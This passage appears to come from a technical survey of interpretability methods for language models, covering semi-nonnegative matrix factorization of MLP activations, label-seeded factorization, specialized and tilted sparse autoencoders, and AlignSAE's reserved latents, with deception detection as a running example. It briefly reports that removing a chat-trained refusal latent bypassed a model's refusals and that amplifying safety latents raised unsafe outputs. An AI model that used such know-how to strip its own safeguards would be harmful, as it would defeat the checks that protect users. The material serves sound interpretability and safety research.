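The semi-nonnegative variant of NMF (SNMF) requires only the coefficients to be nonnegative, which allows topic-model methods to be used on activations. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, apply SNMF to three language models. They use no seeds, but an analyst can in principle guide either factor.

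### Groups of neurons as components

Each layer of a language model contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both add their results to the token's vector h, called the residual stream. Leaving out some details of recent models, an MLP computes

a = σ(W_K h), MLP(h) = W_V a = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ,

where σ is a fixed nonlinear function, aⱼ is the activation of neuron j, and vⱼ is the j-th column of W_V. Whenever neuron j is active, it adds a multiple of vⱼ to the residual stream.

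Shafran and colleagues collect the vectors a for n tokens as the columns of a matrix A and look for

A ≈ ZY, with Y ≥ 0.

The notation differs from that of the topic models. A is now the data, Z is the dictionary, with one component per column, and Y holds the coefficients. Each column zᵢ is a weighted group of neurons that tend to be active together. To keep the groups small, the algorithm keeps only the 1 per cent of entries in each column with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. An MLP layer in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, so about 140 remain in each group. Multiplying a group by W_V gives the direction it writes to the residual stream, fᵢ = W_V zᵢ. Each component is therefore tied to particular neurons, unlike a feature from an SAE trained on the residual stream.

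The algorithm starts from random matrices and alternates between two updates:

Z ← AYᵀ(YYᵀ + εI)⁻¹

Y ← Y ⊙ √( ([ZᵀA]₊ + [ZᵀZ]₋Y) / ([ZᵀA]₋ + [ZᵀZ]₊Y) )

The update for Z is ordinary least squares, with a small ε to keep the inverse stable. In the update for Y, [M]₊ keeps the positive entries of M, [M]₋ keeps the absolute values of the negative entries, and the division and square root are entry by entry. The numerator minus the denominator equals ZᵀA − ZᵀZY, so a positive coefficient grows exactly when its direction has a larger dot product with the activation than with the current reconstruction. Because the update multiplies each coefficient by a factor, a coefficient that starts at zero stays at zero.

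### Detection and steering

Shafran and colleagues applied SNMF to Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small, with 100 to 400 components per layer. To build a very small data set, they drew 20 concepts at random from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE latents, and had GPT-4o-mini write ten sentences about each.

To test detection, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini describe what the texts with a component's highest coefficients had in common, then write five new sentences that fit the description and five that did not. For each sentence, they took the highest cosine similarity between the component and any token's activation. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the average for the fitting sentences to the average for the others, so zero means no difference. More than three quarters of the components scored above zero. On Llama, the average score was 2.99 in the first layer, 0.81 in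 layer 12 and 0.48 in the last layer. If the logarithm is natural, these are ratios of about 20, 2.2 and 1.6. With 100 components, SNMF did about as well as latents from Llama Scope and Gemma Scope, two public collections of SAEs, and better than SAEs with 100 latents trained on the same 200 sentences.

For steering, the researchers gave the model the prompt "I think that" and amplified one component while it wrote. They tried seven strengths and both signs, with eight continuations each, and GPT-4o-mini rated the results from 0 to 2 for concept expression and for fluency. They scored each component at its best setting, using the harmonic mean of the two ratings. SNMF beat the SAEs in every layer tested and often matched or beat difference in means. Its average scores on Llama were 0.10 in the first layer, 0.27 in layer 8, 0.31 in layer 16, 0.45 in layer 23 and 0.31 in the last layer. The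 best of these is less than a quarter of the maximum, so none of the methods steered the model very well.

The comparison also provides little evidence about concepts that an analyst chooses in advance. The researchers gave difference in means 72 sentences with each concept and 72 without, but SNMF or an SAE had already found those concepts. In the later layers, they based each component's description on the words that its direction promotes, then measured whether amplifying the component made the model write about those words. Also, 200 sentences are very little data for an SAE. The researchers trained 252 small SAEs to find reasonable settings and still reported that training was unstable at that size. Barez and colleagues conclude that SNMF is competitive with SAEs in small evaluations and that systematic large-scale comparisons are still scarce.

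Increasing the number of components from 100 to 400 generally improved detection, but made it worse in layer 12 of Gemma, perhaps because the sentences did not contain enough separate concepts there. Three ways of choosing the starting matrices gave similar average scores. This suggests that detection quality does not depend much on that choice, though the three runs may have found different components.

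Later work by some of the same researchers is much larger in scale but does not add guidance. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) divide activation space into as many as 32,000 regions, each with its own centre and ten directions of variation, and fit them to 100 million activations. They report better steering than SAEs in most settings.

### Selecting components with labels afterwards

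The simplest way to use labels is to run the factorization without them and then use them to choose among its components, as Anthropic did with the latents of Claude 3 Sonnet. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) do this in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* to remove knowledge of a topic from a model. For each of 18 topics, such as Harry Potter, heroin and uranium, they run SNMF on 300 Wikipedia sentences about the topic and 300 neutral ones, with 100 components per layer for Gemma and 200 for Llama. They keep a component if its average coefficient on tokens found only in the topic sentences is more than twice its average on tokens found only in the neutral ones.

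A language model then checks the remaining components in two steps. It first describes each component's tokens without being given the topic, then judges whether the description fits the topic. Suslik and colleagues separate the steps because a model given the topic "Harry Potter" may see it in any group of tokens containing "wizard" or "magic". Using the coefficients, they identified an average of 28 relevant components per topic in Gemma and 90 in Llama across all layers, or between 1 and 2 per cent of the components.

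Removing the selected directions from the MLP weights lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the topic from 73 to 44 per cent on Gemma and from 84 to 44 per cent on Llama, where random guessing would score 25 per cent. The components are clearly related to the topic, but accuracy on neighbouring topics also fell, from 89 to 70 per cent on Gemma and from 92 to 75 per cent on Llama. CRISP, which selects SAE latents in a similar way and fine-tunes the model to suppress them, lowered accuracy on the topic further, to 33 per cent on Gemma and 37 per cent on Llama, with about the same damage to neighbouring topics. SNMF's advantage in steering therefore did not carry over to topics chosen in advance, though the two methods edit the model so differently that this result cannot be attributed to the components alone.

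Labels used this way cannot create a component, because every component forms without them. They therefore cannot help when a concept is too weak or too rare to get a component, which is the reason to seed the factorization itself.

### From words to neurons

Someone who seeds a topic model with "economy" knows what the word means and that its row in the matrix counts its occurrences. When the rows are neurons, nobody knows in advance what a given row represents or whether its sign matters, and the rows also differ in scale. An analyst looking for deception usually has examples of deception rather than a list of deception neurons. It is therefore more natural to guide the factorization of activations through Y, where the columns are texts that a person can read and label, than through Z.

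The difference also affects how we check the result. A reader can judge a guided topic by its top words, but a component's top neurons mean nothing by themselves, so Shafran and colleagues name components by reading the texts with the highest coefficients in Y. If labels have already raised those coefficients on the examples marked as deceptive, the top texts will be about deception regardless of what the activations contain.

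### Ways to seed the factorization

Labels on examples can enter through the same kind of term as in semi-supervised topic models. Let ℓ be a row with a 1 for each example that has the concept and a 0 for each that does not, and let b be a row with one weight per component. A guided version of SNMF would minimise

‖A − ZY‖² + λ‖ℓ − bY‖², with Y ≥ 0.

This illustrative objective adds the label term from a topic model to the factorization of Shafran and colleagues, who did not test such a term. Setting b to (1, 0, …, 0) ties the concept to the first component, while leaving b free lets any combination of components predict the label. A mask can drop the examples without labels, as in Li and colleagues' version for documents.

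As with documents, the label acts like an extra row of data, here an artificial neuron with weight √λ that is active exactly on the labelled examples. The existing updates therefore still work, except that in the update for Y, ZᵀA becomes ZᵀA + λbᵀℓ and ZᵀZ becomes ZᵀZ + λbᵀb. For ordinary NMF, *Applying non-negative matrix factorization with covariates to label matrix for classification* (2025) describes other variants, which penalise differences between the coefficients of examples with the same label. An analyst can also impose a harder constraint without a penalty by starting one component's coefficients at zero on every neutral example. The updates never change a zero, so that component can form only from the other examples.

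At the far end of this range, the analyst fixes the coefficients completely. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) does so for image classifiers: it sets the coefficients to the similarity between each part of an image and a verbal description of each concept, and learns only the directions. Every direction then has a name before anyone has looked at the activations. Fixing a single row of Y to the labels gives, by least squares,

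z = Aℓᵀ/(ℓℓᵀ),

which is the average activation over the labelled examples. If a second component has a coefficient of 1 on every example, z becomes exactly the difference in means. A large λ thus turns seeded factorization into the supervised method that it was meant to improve on. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) makes a related point about image models, showing that supervised concept layers and unsupervised dictionaries both fit one template with nonnegative coefficients.

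One reason to stay short of that limit is that, according to Shafran and colleagues, difference in means picks up unrelated content that happens to occur in the positive examples. In a factorization, other components can account for some of that content, so the labelled direction has to explain only what remains.

A second option is to seed a direction in Z, for instance with a difference in means computed on a few examples. Using the seed only as a starting point gives weak guidance, because the update for Z recomputes every direction from A and Y. The seed has an effect only if the algorithm updates Y first, and later rounds can still move the component elsewhere. Holding the direction fixed prevents this, but then the factorization no longer tests it. Even a random direction gets positive coefficients on many examples, since the activation only has to point to the same side. It is more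 useful to measure how much the fixed direction lowers the reconstruction error compared with random directions of the same kind.

The third option is to choose the neurons and let the algorithm learn their weights. The algorithm would keep each column's entries for the chosen neurons instead of its largest 1 per cent. This option is the closest to seed words, and some evidence suggests that groups of neurons can represent a concept. Shafran and colleagues found a core of neurons shared by all seven weekday components of GPT-2. Amplifying this core in GPT-2 Large raised the logits (the scores that the model converts into probabilities) of all seven names by between 4.7 and 6.0. Amplifying the neurons found only in the Monday component raised "Monday" by 2.0 and lowered each of the other days by between 0.1 and 1.2. An analyst could seed a weekday component with the shared core. For deception,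 an analyst would first need labelled examples or another factorization to find such a group.

### When the labels supply the component

A very small case shows what the label term can do. Take four examples with two activation coordinates each, where only the last two examples have the concept:

A has rows (2, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), and ℓ = (0, 0, 1, 1).

With one component, A ≈ zy, where z has two entries and y has four. The pattern in the upper row has an energy (the sum of its squared entries) of 8, and the pattern in the lower row has an energy of 2. Without labels, the best component reproduces the upper row, with direction z = (2, 0) and coefficients y = (1, 1, 0, 0), and leaves an error of 2. The concept is in the data, but its pattern has too little energy for the only component to represent it.

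The label term adds 2λ to this component's total, because its coefficients are zero on both labelled examples. The alternative, with coefficients (0, 0, 1, 1) and direction (0, 1), fits the labels perfectly and leaves an error of 8. Its total is lower when 2 + 2λ exceeds 8, that is, when λ is above 3. The direction (0, 1) is a real pattern in the activations, and the labels have led the factorization to it, as the analyst intended.

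Now replace the lower row with zeros, so that the activations contain no pattern for the concept. Reproducing the upper row leaves no error in A and still costs 2λ for the labels. Fitting the labels still costs 8:

| Component | Total loss with lower row (0, 0, 1, 1) | Total loss with lower row (0, 0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 + 2λ | 2λ |
| Coefficients (0, 0, 1, 1) | 8 | 8 |
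| λ needed for the labelled component | above 3 | above 4 |

With λ above 4, the best component again has coefficients (0, 0, 1, 1), but its direction is (0, 0). The coefficients match the labels because they were fitted to them. An analyst who looked only at Y would see the same perfect detector in both cases.

The thresholds follow a simple rule when the patterns do not overlap. Let s be the energy of the labelled pattern in the activations, t the energy of the pattern that it has to displace, and m the number of labelled examples. The labelled component forms when

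λ > (t − s)/m,

which gives (8 − 2)/2 = 3 and (8 − 0)/2 = 4. A value of 3.5 would therefore admit the real component and reject the empty one. But choosing it requires knowing s, which is what the analyst is trying to find out. The rule also shows why rare concepts are risky. With few labelled examples, m is small and λ has to be large, and for a weak concept the threshold is hardly lower than for one that is absent.

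Adding components lowers the threshold, because with k components the labelled pattern has to displace only the k-th strongest of the other patterns. In the example, if the lower row is (0, 0, 1, 1), two components can reproduce both patterns even without guidance, and labels help only to separate them. If the lower row is zero, one component can reproduce the upper row, and the other can fit the labels with an empty direction for any λ above zero. More components therefore make it easier to recover a weak concept, but also easier to invent one that is absent from the activations.

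### Looking for an empty component

Comparing the reconstruction errors with and without guidance, as one can for topics, fails here with two components because both factorizations reproduce the activations exactly. An empty direction adds nothing to the reconstruction, so it cannot increase the error.

*FACE* (2025) adds a term to NMF that penalises changes in an image classifier's predictions when the rebuilt activations replace the original ones. The guidance comes from the model's output rather than from labels. But removing an empty component changes neither the rebuilt activations nor the predictions, so this term would not exclude it either.

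The norm of the component does reveal the problem. The length of z alone is not enough, because we can double z and halve y without changing their product. Suslik and colleagues therefore scale each row of Y to length 1 and move the scale into Z. In the original example, the strong pattern's direction then has a length of about 2.83, the weak pattern's about 1.41, and the empty component's 0.

Real activations are noisier. The average of m unrelated vectors of equal length is about 1/√m times as long as each vector, so a component fitted to ten randomly labelled examples could be about a third as long as a typical activation. A sensible baseline is the norm that the same procedure produces with shuffled labels.

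The norm can also be misleading when directions may have negative entries. For the data with the empty lower row, another exact solution gives the first component the direction (2, 0) on all four examples and the labelled component the direction (−2, 0) on the last two. The labelled component then has a substantial norm, but it only cancels the first component where the first pattern is absent. Difference in means would also return (−2, 0).

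A better check computes the coefficients of new examples without using their labels. Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2024), in *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, do this in an image-captioning model. They factorize its internal representations of a chosen word, such as "dog", into 20 components and then hold the dictionary fixed. In the present notation, a new activation x gets the coefficients

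y(x) = argmin over y ≥ 0 of ‖x − Zy‖² + μΣᵢyᵢ.

This formula doesn't use labels. In the original example, a new activation (0, 1) gets a coefficient close to 1 on the labelled component if μ is small. In the version with the empty row, the coefficients matched the labels perfectly in training but don't match them on new examples. A new example with the concept has the activation (0, 0), so its coefficient is zero. The solution that cancels the other component fails too, because the penalty makes both coefficients zero when there is nothing to reconstruct.

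The penalty has to be small relative to the component, because a strong penalty can make a weak component look empty. For the weak but real direction (0, 1), the coefficient of the activation (0, 1) is 1 − μ/2. It falls to one half at μ = 1, the value that Parekh and colleagues use, and to zero at μ = 2.

An analyst cannot detect a confound from the norm or held-out coefficients. Suppose the second coordinate records question marks, and every example labelled as deceptive contains one. The matrix and labels are then the same as in the original example. A λ above 3 returns the direction (0, 1) with an acceptable norm, and new examples from the same source get the right coefficients. To distinguish deception from question marks, the analyst needs deceptive statements without question marks and honest questions that have them.

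## Guiding discovery through the choice of training data

Adding a label term to the objective can create an empty component, because the objective then rewards agreement with the labels. An analyst can avoid this by leaving the objective unchanged and selecting the dictionary's training text instead. A concept too rare in web text to get its own latent may be common in a selected collection, and an ordinary SAE trained on that collection may form a latent for it.

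### A refusal latent that web text misses

In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tried this approach with refusal. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a very small chat model. One was trained on 400 million tokens from the Pile, a large mixed text collection, and the other on the same number of tokens from conversations between users and chatbots.

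They computed a reference refusal direction by difference in means from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, then tried to reconstruct it from a few latents of each SAE. It took more than 32 latents from the Pile SAE to reconstruct the direction better than a single latent from the chat SAE did. That chat latent fired mainly on the markers that end a user's turn after a harmful request, while the closest Pile latent fired on harmful words such as "bomb". Removing the chat latent's direction from every layer bypassed refusals slightly more often than removing the refusal direction.

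The training text mattered more than whether the activations came from the base or the chat model. An SAE trained on chat data with base model activations reconstructed the refusal direction better than the Pile SAE trained on the chat model. This also leaves some doubt about what the chat latent represents. A base model has had no chat training and has little reason to refuse, so the latent may only indicate that a harmful request has just ended. The comparison covers one small model, with one SAE per dataset.

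### From a small seed to a specialized dictionary

Chat logs are easy to find, but for many target concepts an analyst has only a few pages of examples. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, introduced Specialized Sparse Autoencoders for this case. In their main experiment, they used a seed of 9,200 tokens from physics papers as a query to retrieve 13.9 million tokens, about 1,500 times as many, from the web pages on which a general SAE had already trained.

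They compared several ways of retrieving text. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the seed, giving rare words more weight. Dense retrieval turns each text into a vector with a neural network and ranks documents by cosine similarity, so it can find a passage on the same subject in different words. TracIn reranks the best 1 per cent from either method by the dot product

∇L(z) · ∇L(z′),

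where L is the loss of the general SAE, z is a candidate text and z′ is the seed. A large positive value means that a small training step on z would also lower the loss on the seed.

Muhamed and colleagues then trained the general SAE for another 1,000 steps on the retrieved text. This SAE had 16,384 latents and covered one layer of Gemma 2B. The loss was still reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, and no latent had a label. To evaluate the result, they replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted physics text at a given sparsity. Every retrieval method beat fine-tuning on unselected web pages. Dense retrieval beat BM25, and reranking with TracIn helped a little more.

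A second test used 700,000 tokens of physics instructions to check whether the SAE had learned physics or just the format of physics papers. BM25 did much worse on this test. Training for several passes on the seed text improved results on papers but worsened them on instructions, which suggests the SAE had overfitted to the seed's format. The methods ranked similarly for toxicity, where Muhamed and colleagues expanded 4,072 seed tokens to 5.25 million.

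They also listed the ten tokens that each latent's direction promotes most. With dense retrieval, these lists included more of the tokens that are rare in physics papers. This is only indirect evidence about rare concepts, since a latent for deception might not promote the word "lie".

### Weighting the worst-reconstructed text

Some concepts are rare even within the selected text, and an average loss gives them little weight. Muhamed and colleagues therefore also tried a tilted loss,

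(1/t) · log( (1/N) Σᵢ e^(t·Lᵢ) ),

where Lᵢ is the ordinary SAE loss on example i and N is the number of examples in a batch. As t approaches zero, this becomes the average loss. As t grows, it approaches the largest single loss.

Suppose a dictionary has a loss of 1 on a common example and 3 on a rare one, for an average of 2. With t = 1, the tilted loss is log((e¹ + e³)/2) ≈ 2.43, and the rare example has e² ≈ 7.4 times as much influence on the next training step as the common one. A second dictionary with a loss of 2.2 on both examples has a worse average (2.2 against 2) but a better tilted loss (2.2 against 2.43). Tilting favours the second dictionary because it handles the rare example better, even though it does worse on the common one.

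Muhamed and colleagues used far larger values of t, 500 and one billion. At t = 500, a difference of 0.01 between two losses changes their relative weight by a factor of e⁵ ≈ 148. At one billion, practically only the example with the highest loss in each batch counts. That example may contain a rare concept, but it may also be garbled, or combine so many common concepts that it needs many latents and so has a large sparsity penalty. The tilt favours all these kinds of text equally, so only the retrieval step makes it likely that the extra weight goes to the target domain.

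With tilting, the lists of promoted tokens included even more of the rare tokens. For physics, reconstruction stayed competitive only when roughly 85 to 100 latents were active at once. Tilting also made the latents easier to describe. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, wrote a description of each latent and then used it to predict which new texts would activate the latent. Its predictions were better for tilted SAEs than for the general baseline, while specialized SAEs without tilting did not improve on that baseline. Muhamed and colleagues think that tilting produces broader latents, which miss fewer cases but allow less precise control. Such latents would be more useful for detecting a behaviour than for editing it out.

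### Removing gender from a job classifier

Muhamed and colleagues tested editing on Bias in Bios, a dataset of short professional biographies. They trained a classifier on activations of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses, so the classifier learned to rely on gender. They then removed the latents that contributed most to this reliance. For the specialized SAEs, they retrieved 8 million tokens using five biographies as the seed.

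The table gives the classifier's accuracy on whichever of the four groups (male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses) it handled worst. This was 24.4 per cent before any editing.

| Dictionary | After removing latents | After also retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| General, 32,768 latents | 76.0 | 89.0 |
| Specialized, 32,768 latents | 88.5 | 89.5 |
| General, cut to 4,096 latents | 48.6 | 57.1 |
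| Specialized, from the 4,096 latents | 78.8 | 88.5 |

Retraining the classifier reduces the reported gain of 12.5 percentage points, from 76.0% to 88.5%, to half a point. The gain persists after retraining only for the small dictionary, which had lost many of its latents.

The result is weak evidence about rare concepts, because gender is common in ordinary text. Muhamed and colleagues also used labelled biographies from all four groups to decide which latents to remove. They did not fine-tune a general SAE on 8 million random tokens for comparison, so some of the gain may come from the additional training rather than the choice of text.

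### How far to specialize

Other researchers train SAEs from scratch on domain text. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 models on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained 15 to 20 per cent more of the variance in activations than the general SAEs of Gemma Scope. They had latents for infectious mononucleosis and taste sensations, whereas the examples from Gemma Scope included latents for "often" and "used". But about 94 per cent of the training examples came from one collection of entrance-exam questions. An SAE that fits those questions well may do worse on clinical notes, just as the physics SAE did worse on text that didn't follow its seed's template.

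Specializing an existing SAE can also make it worse at reconstructing general text. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a general SAE on United Nations debates. The share of variance it explained rose from about 0.69 to 0.85 on debates but fell from 0.72 to 0.52 on general text. Their alternative was to keep the general SAE fixed and train a second, smaller one on its reconstruction error, h − ĥ, in the chosen domain. The sum of the two outputs explained 0.77 of the variance on debates and still explained 0.72 on general text. However, the new latents describe only what the first SAE missed, so if general latents already reconstruct part of a deception vector, the second SAE can capture only the rest.

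### Choosing among dictionaries for safety text

In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's activations for queries and responses about pornography, politics, violence and terrorism. They also used human knowledge to choose among the trained SAEs. A language model rewrote 10,000 queries to remove the safety concept while keeping everything else as similar as possible. For each latent, they computed the share of pairs in which it fired on the original query but not the rewritten one. They scored each SAE by how many of its latents had a share above 0.25.

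The SAEs below all have 20,480 latents and use the MLP output of the same layer. The last column shows the number of safety latents found by the full filtering and explanation procedure.

| Active latents (k) | Reconstruction error | Latents with a share above 0.25 | Safety latents found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 130 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 406 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 215 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 25 | 264 |
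| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 3 | 0 |

The dictionary with the lowest reconstruction error yielded no safety latents, so an analyst who chose by that measure would have picked the worst dictionary. The close match between the last two columns is less impressive than it looks, because the filter for safety latents also used contrast pairs.

The final database describes 1,758 latents in five layers. To test a description, a language model uses it to predict where the latent will fire. Predicting for eight segments of a text instead of for every token cut the cost by about 55 per cent, and the scores still had a correlation of 0.8 with the token-level scores.

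Some of the latents respond to surface patterns. Three latents fired on the web addresses of real pornographic sites. When Weng and colleagues tried invented addresses that looked similar, one latent mostly stayed off, but the other two responded to features of the address itself, such as number strings and domain endings.

Two steering tests give some evidence that the model uses these latents. Amplifying a pornography latent raised the share of unsafe responses from 22 to 74 per cent, but accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 49.8 to 27.9 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Amplifying a profanity latent caused less loss of accuracy. At one strength, unsafe responses to abusive English queries rose from 0 to 84 per cent, with MMLU accuracy at 43.7 per cent. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence is correlational.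 Because they trained every SAE on safety text, their comparison cannot show what that text contributed. The four domains do not include deception.

### How selected text can merge concepts

The choice of data changes which concepts occur together, and so which ones training pushes the dictionary to separate. It cannot produce a component that merely copies a label, because the loss contains no labels.

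Suppose that deception adds a vector c to an activation and email style adds a vector u, both of length 1 and at right angles. One dictionary has the directions c and u. Another has u and the merged direction (c + u)/√2. With the L1 loss and λ = 0.1, the best coefficients give the following comparison:

- On a deceptive email, the merged dictionary's loss is lower by about 0.056, because it needs only one latent.
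- On deception outside emails, its loss is higher by about 0.47, because neither of its directions fits well.
- On an honest email, the losses are equal.

The merged dictionary therefore does better when deceptive emails outnumber other deceptive texts by more than about eight to one. General web text may well stay below that ratio, but text retrieved using only scam emails as seeds could easily exceed it. To lower the ratio, the analyst needs to add examples of deception in other settings. Adding honest emails would not help, because both dictionaries reconstruct them equally well.

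*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (Nagilla, Manta and colleagues, 2026) reports a confound of this kind in real data. The researchers trained an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions from reinforcement learning, using the reward only to choose the texts. Over all latents, the two groups barely separated, with a silhouette score of 0.005, where 1 means tight, distinct clusters and 0 means overlapping ones. The score was 0.79 over the latents that the researchers had selected for separating the groups.

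The difference also largely reflected whether a solution was complete. A boxed final answer appeared in 99 per cent of the high-reward solutions and 69 per cent of the others. Length, a boxed answer and a properly closed reasoning section together predicted a solution's group with an AUC of 0.70. An analyst who called these latents "good reasoning" would therefore have been largely describing finished answers. A general SAE for the same model had no latent that separated the groups. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that their SAE had fitted its small training set. They did not train one on unfiltered solutions, which would show whether the reward filter was responsible.

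Selected text can also be unlike anything the model normally handles. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of SAEs from different random starts on Pythia 2.8B, a model without instruction training. The two SAEs in a pair shared 29 per cent of their latents when trained on text the model had generated, but only 13 per cent when trained on FLAN, a collection of instructions. On other models, ordinary web text gave about as much agreement as generated text, or slightly more. These results are a reason to retrieve examples from a pretraining corpus, as Muhamed and colleagues did, rather than write new ones.

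Small collections also make individual latents less reproducible. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. At 5 million tokens, about the size of the toxicity collection, reconstruction was close to the reference, but for one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, only 2 per cent of latents had a strict match in the reference. At 50 million, 29 per cent did. Full agreement is unrealistic, since even the runs that Paulo and Belrose compared on identical data differed widely. Fine-tuning should also give more stable results than training from scratch, because each run starts from the same latents. Even so, good reconstruction after a few million tokens does not show that a second run would find the same deception latent. Repeating the retrieval with seeds from a different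 source would test both whether the latent is stable and how much it depends on the original context.

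## Reserving labelled latents in a sparse autoencoder

An analyst who selects the training text still has to wait to see whether a latent for deception forms, and then find it among thousands of others. With labels, the analyst can instead reserve a few latents in advance, one for each concept on a list, and train each to respond to its concept. The other latents are free, meaning that they have no labels and only help to rebuild the activation. Most versions also include something to keep the free latents from duplicating the reserved ones.

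The coefficients then divide into a short list r for the reserved latents and a long list f for the free ones, and the decoder computes

ĥ = W_r r + W_f f + b.

For each concept, the analyst gets a coefficient that should indicate whether the concept is present, and a column of W_r that they can add to an activation to introduce the concept.

### The losses of AlignSAE

The most detailed version comes from Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*. They train in two phases, by analogy with language models, which first learn from raw text and later from instructions. In the first phase, the dictionary only learns to reconstruct activations. The second phase adds three losses:

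- Binding: −log( exp(r_c) / Σₖ exp(rₖ) )
- Decorrelation: Σₖ Σⱼ cov(rₖ, fⱼ)²
- Answer prediction: −log p_c(t | r_c)

Here c is the labelled concept. The binding loss is small when the reserved latent for c has a much higher coefficient than the other reserved latents. With six reserved latents, a coefficient of 2 on the right one and 0 on the rest gives a probability of 0.60, and raising that to 0.99 requires a coefficient of about 6.2. The decorrelation loss penalises any free latent whose coefficient rises and falls with that of a reserved one. For answer prediction, a small extra network for each concept must predict t, the first token of the correct answer, from the number r_c alone.

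These losses have weights of 1, 0.01 and 0.5, compared with 1 for reconstruction and 0.001 for sparsity. Skipping the first phase hardly affected the reserved latents, which matched their concepts slightly more often on held-out questions (97 per cent against 95), but it made the rest of the dictionary worse. Reconstruction error rose from 0.026 to 0.041, and the free coefficients were about 13 times as large on average.

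### A test on invented biographies

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on biographies of 1,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. The model then answered questions such as "Where did Jesse Kian Tate go to college?" The SAE took the activation at the last token of the question as input and had six reserved latents, one for each relation. The revised paper uses 10,000 free latents here and an earlier version used 100,000, but both report a swap success of 0.85 at layer 6.

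Binding accuracy is the share of questions on which the correct reserved latent is the strongest of the six, so chance is 0.167. In a swap, the researchers ask the model about one relation and add α times the direction of another relation's latent to the activation. The swap succeeds only if the model gives the same person's correct value for the other relation. For example, the model answered one birth-date question with "24, March, 1964", but answered "Wesleyan University" when the researchers added the university direction.

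| | Layer 0 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Binding accuracy | 0.238 | 1.000 |
| Binding accuracy, new question wordings | 0.165 | 0.912 |
| Best swap success | 0.040 | 0.847 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.00007 | 0.074 |

The paper's abstract gives a swap success of 94.8 per cent, but its tables and results section give 85 per cent. Layers 5 to 8 all responded well to swaps at α = 2. Deeper layers still had nearly one reserved latent per relation but were harder to control, perhaps because the model had already begun to retrieve the answer. The reconstruction errors are not scaled to the size of the activations, so they are little evidence of which layer the SAE reconstructs better.

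The swaps are good evidence that later layers respond to these directions. The university direction is the same for every person, so the model itself must have retrieved "Wesleyan University". At α = 2, three quarters of the failed answers were still of the right kind, such as a city when the target was a city. Success was 0.54 at α = 1, 0.85 at α = 2 and 0.23 at α = 10, so the useful range of α is narrow.

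The paper also reports that each relation occupies about one latent in AlignSAE and hundreds to thousands in an ordinary SAE. This result is weaker than it looks because the formula for AlignSAE covers only the six reserved latents. The AlignSAE figure therefore cannot exceed six, and it leaves out whatever the free latents contain about the relation.

Training without one loss at a time gave the following results:

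| Training | Binding accuracy, new wordings | Best swap success | α for that result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All losses | 0.912 | 0.847 | 2 |
| No binding loss | 0.167 | 0.053 | 0.1 |
| No decorrelation loss | 0.689 | 0.046 | 10 |
| No answer prediction | 0.172 | 0.720 | 100 |

The last row is strange, because the binding loss was still there and should have been enough to train the latents as classifiers. Good detection and good control did not always occur together. The latents trained without answer prediction were useless as detectors, even though their directions still steered the model. When decorrelation was removed instead, the latents detected the relation fairly well but hardly steered the model at all.

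Binding accuracy and swap success also differed widely on a harder task, where each question combined two of 20 relations, as in "Who is the friend of the report of Avery?", and the SAE had 100,000 free latents. Binding accuracy was 100 per cent at both steps, but swaps succeeded at most 7.86 per cent of the time, compared with about 1.5 to 2.7 per cent for an SAE without labels. Yang and colleagues attribute the low swap success to changing the activation at only one position, while the model draws on many positions to find the second person.

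They also trained AlignSAE on earlier checkpoints of the same model. Binding accuracy levelled off well before the model began to answer new questions correctly. A reserved latent can therefore identify a relation almost perfectly from the activations of a model that cannot yet use that relation to answer new questions.

### Concepts that can be absent

Every question in these tests has exactly one relation at each step, and the binding loss depends on that. It compares reserved latents only with one another, so adding 5 to all of them doesn't change the loss. The SAE therefore never learns a threshold below which no relation is present. With a single reserved latent, say for deception, the fraction inside the logarithm is always 1 and the loss is always 0, so the labels have no effect.

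Two latents for "deceptive" and "honest" would restore the comparison, but then a recipe or a list of phone numbers would have to count as one or the other. Deception can also be partial, as when a reply is true in every sentence and still misleading, and a model can refuse one half of a request and fulfil the other. A separate yes-or-no loss for each latent would suit such concepts better:

−y log σ(r − θ) − (1 − y) log(1 − σ(r − θ)),

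where y is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not, and σ turns any number into a probability. The threshold θ is necessary because r cannot be negative, so σ(r) alone would never fall below one half. This loss needs labelled examples without the concept, including ordinary text that has nothing to do with it.

Both losses keep pushing the coefficient up on examples that are already easy to classify, so it does not measure degree. A coefficient of 6 may indicate a clear case of a small lie. Measuring degree would require graded labels, which the biography experiments do not test.

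### Other ways to divide the dictionary

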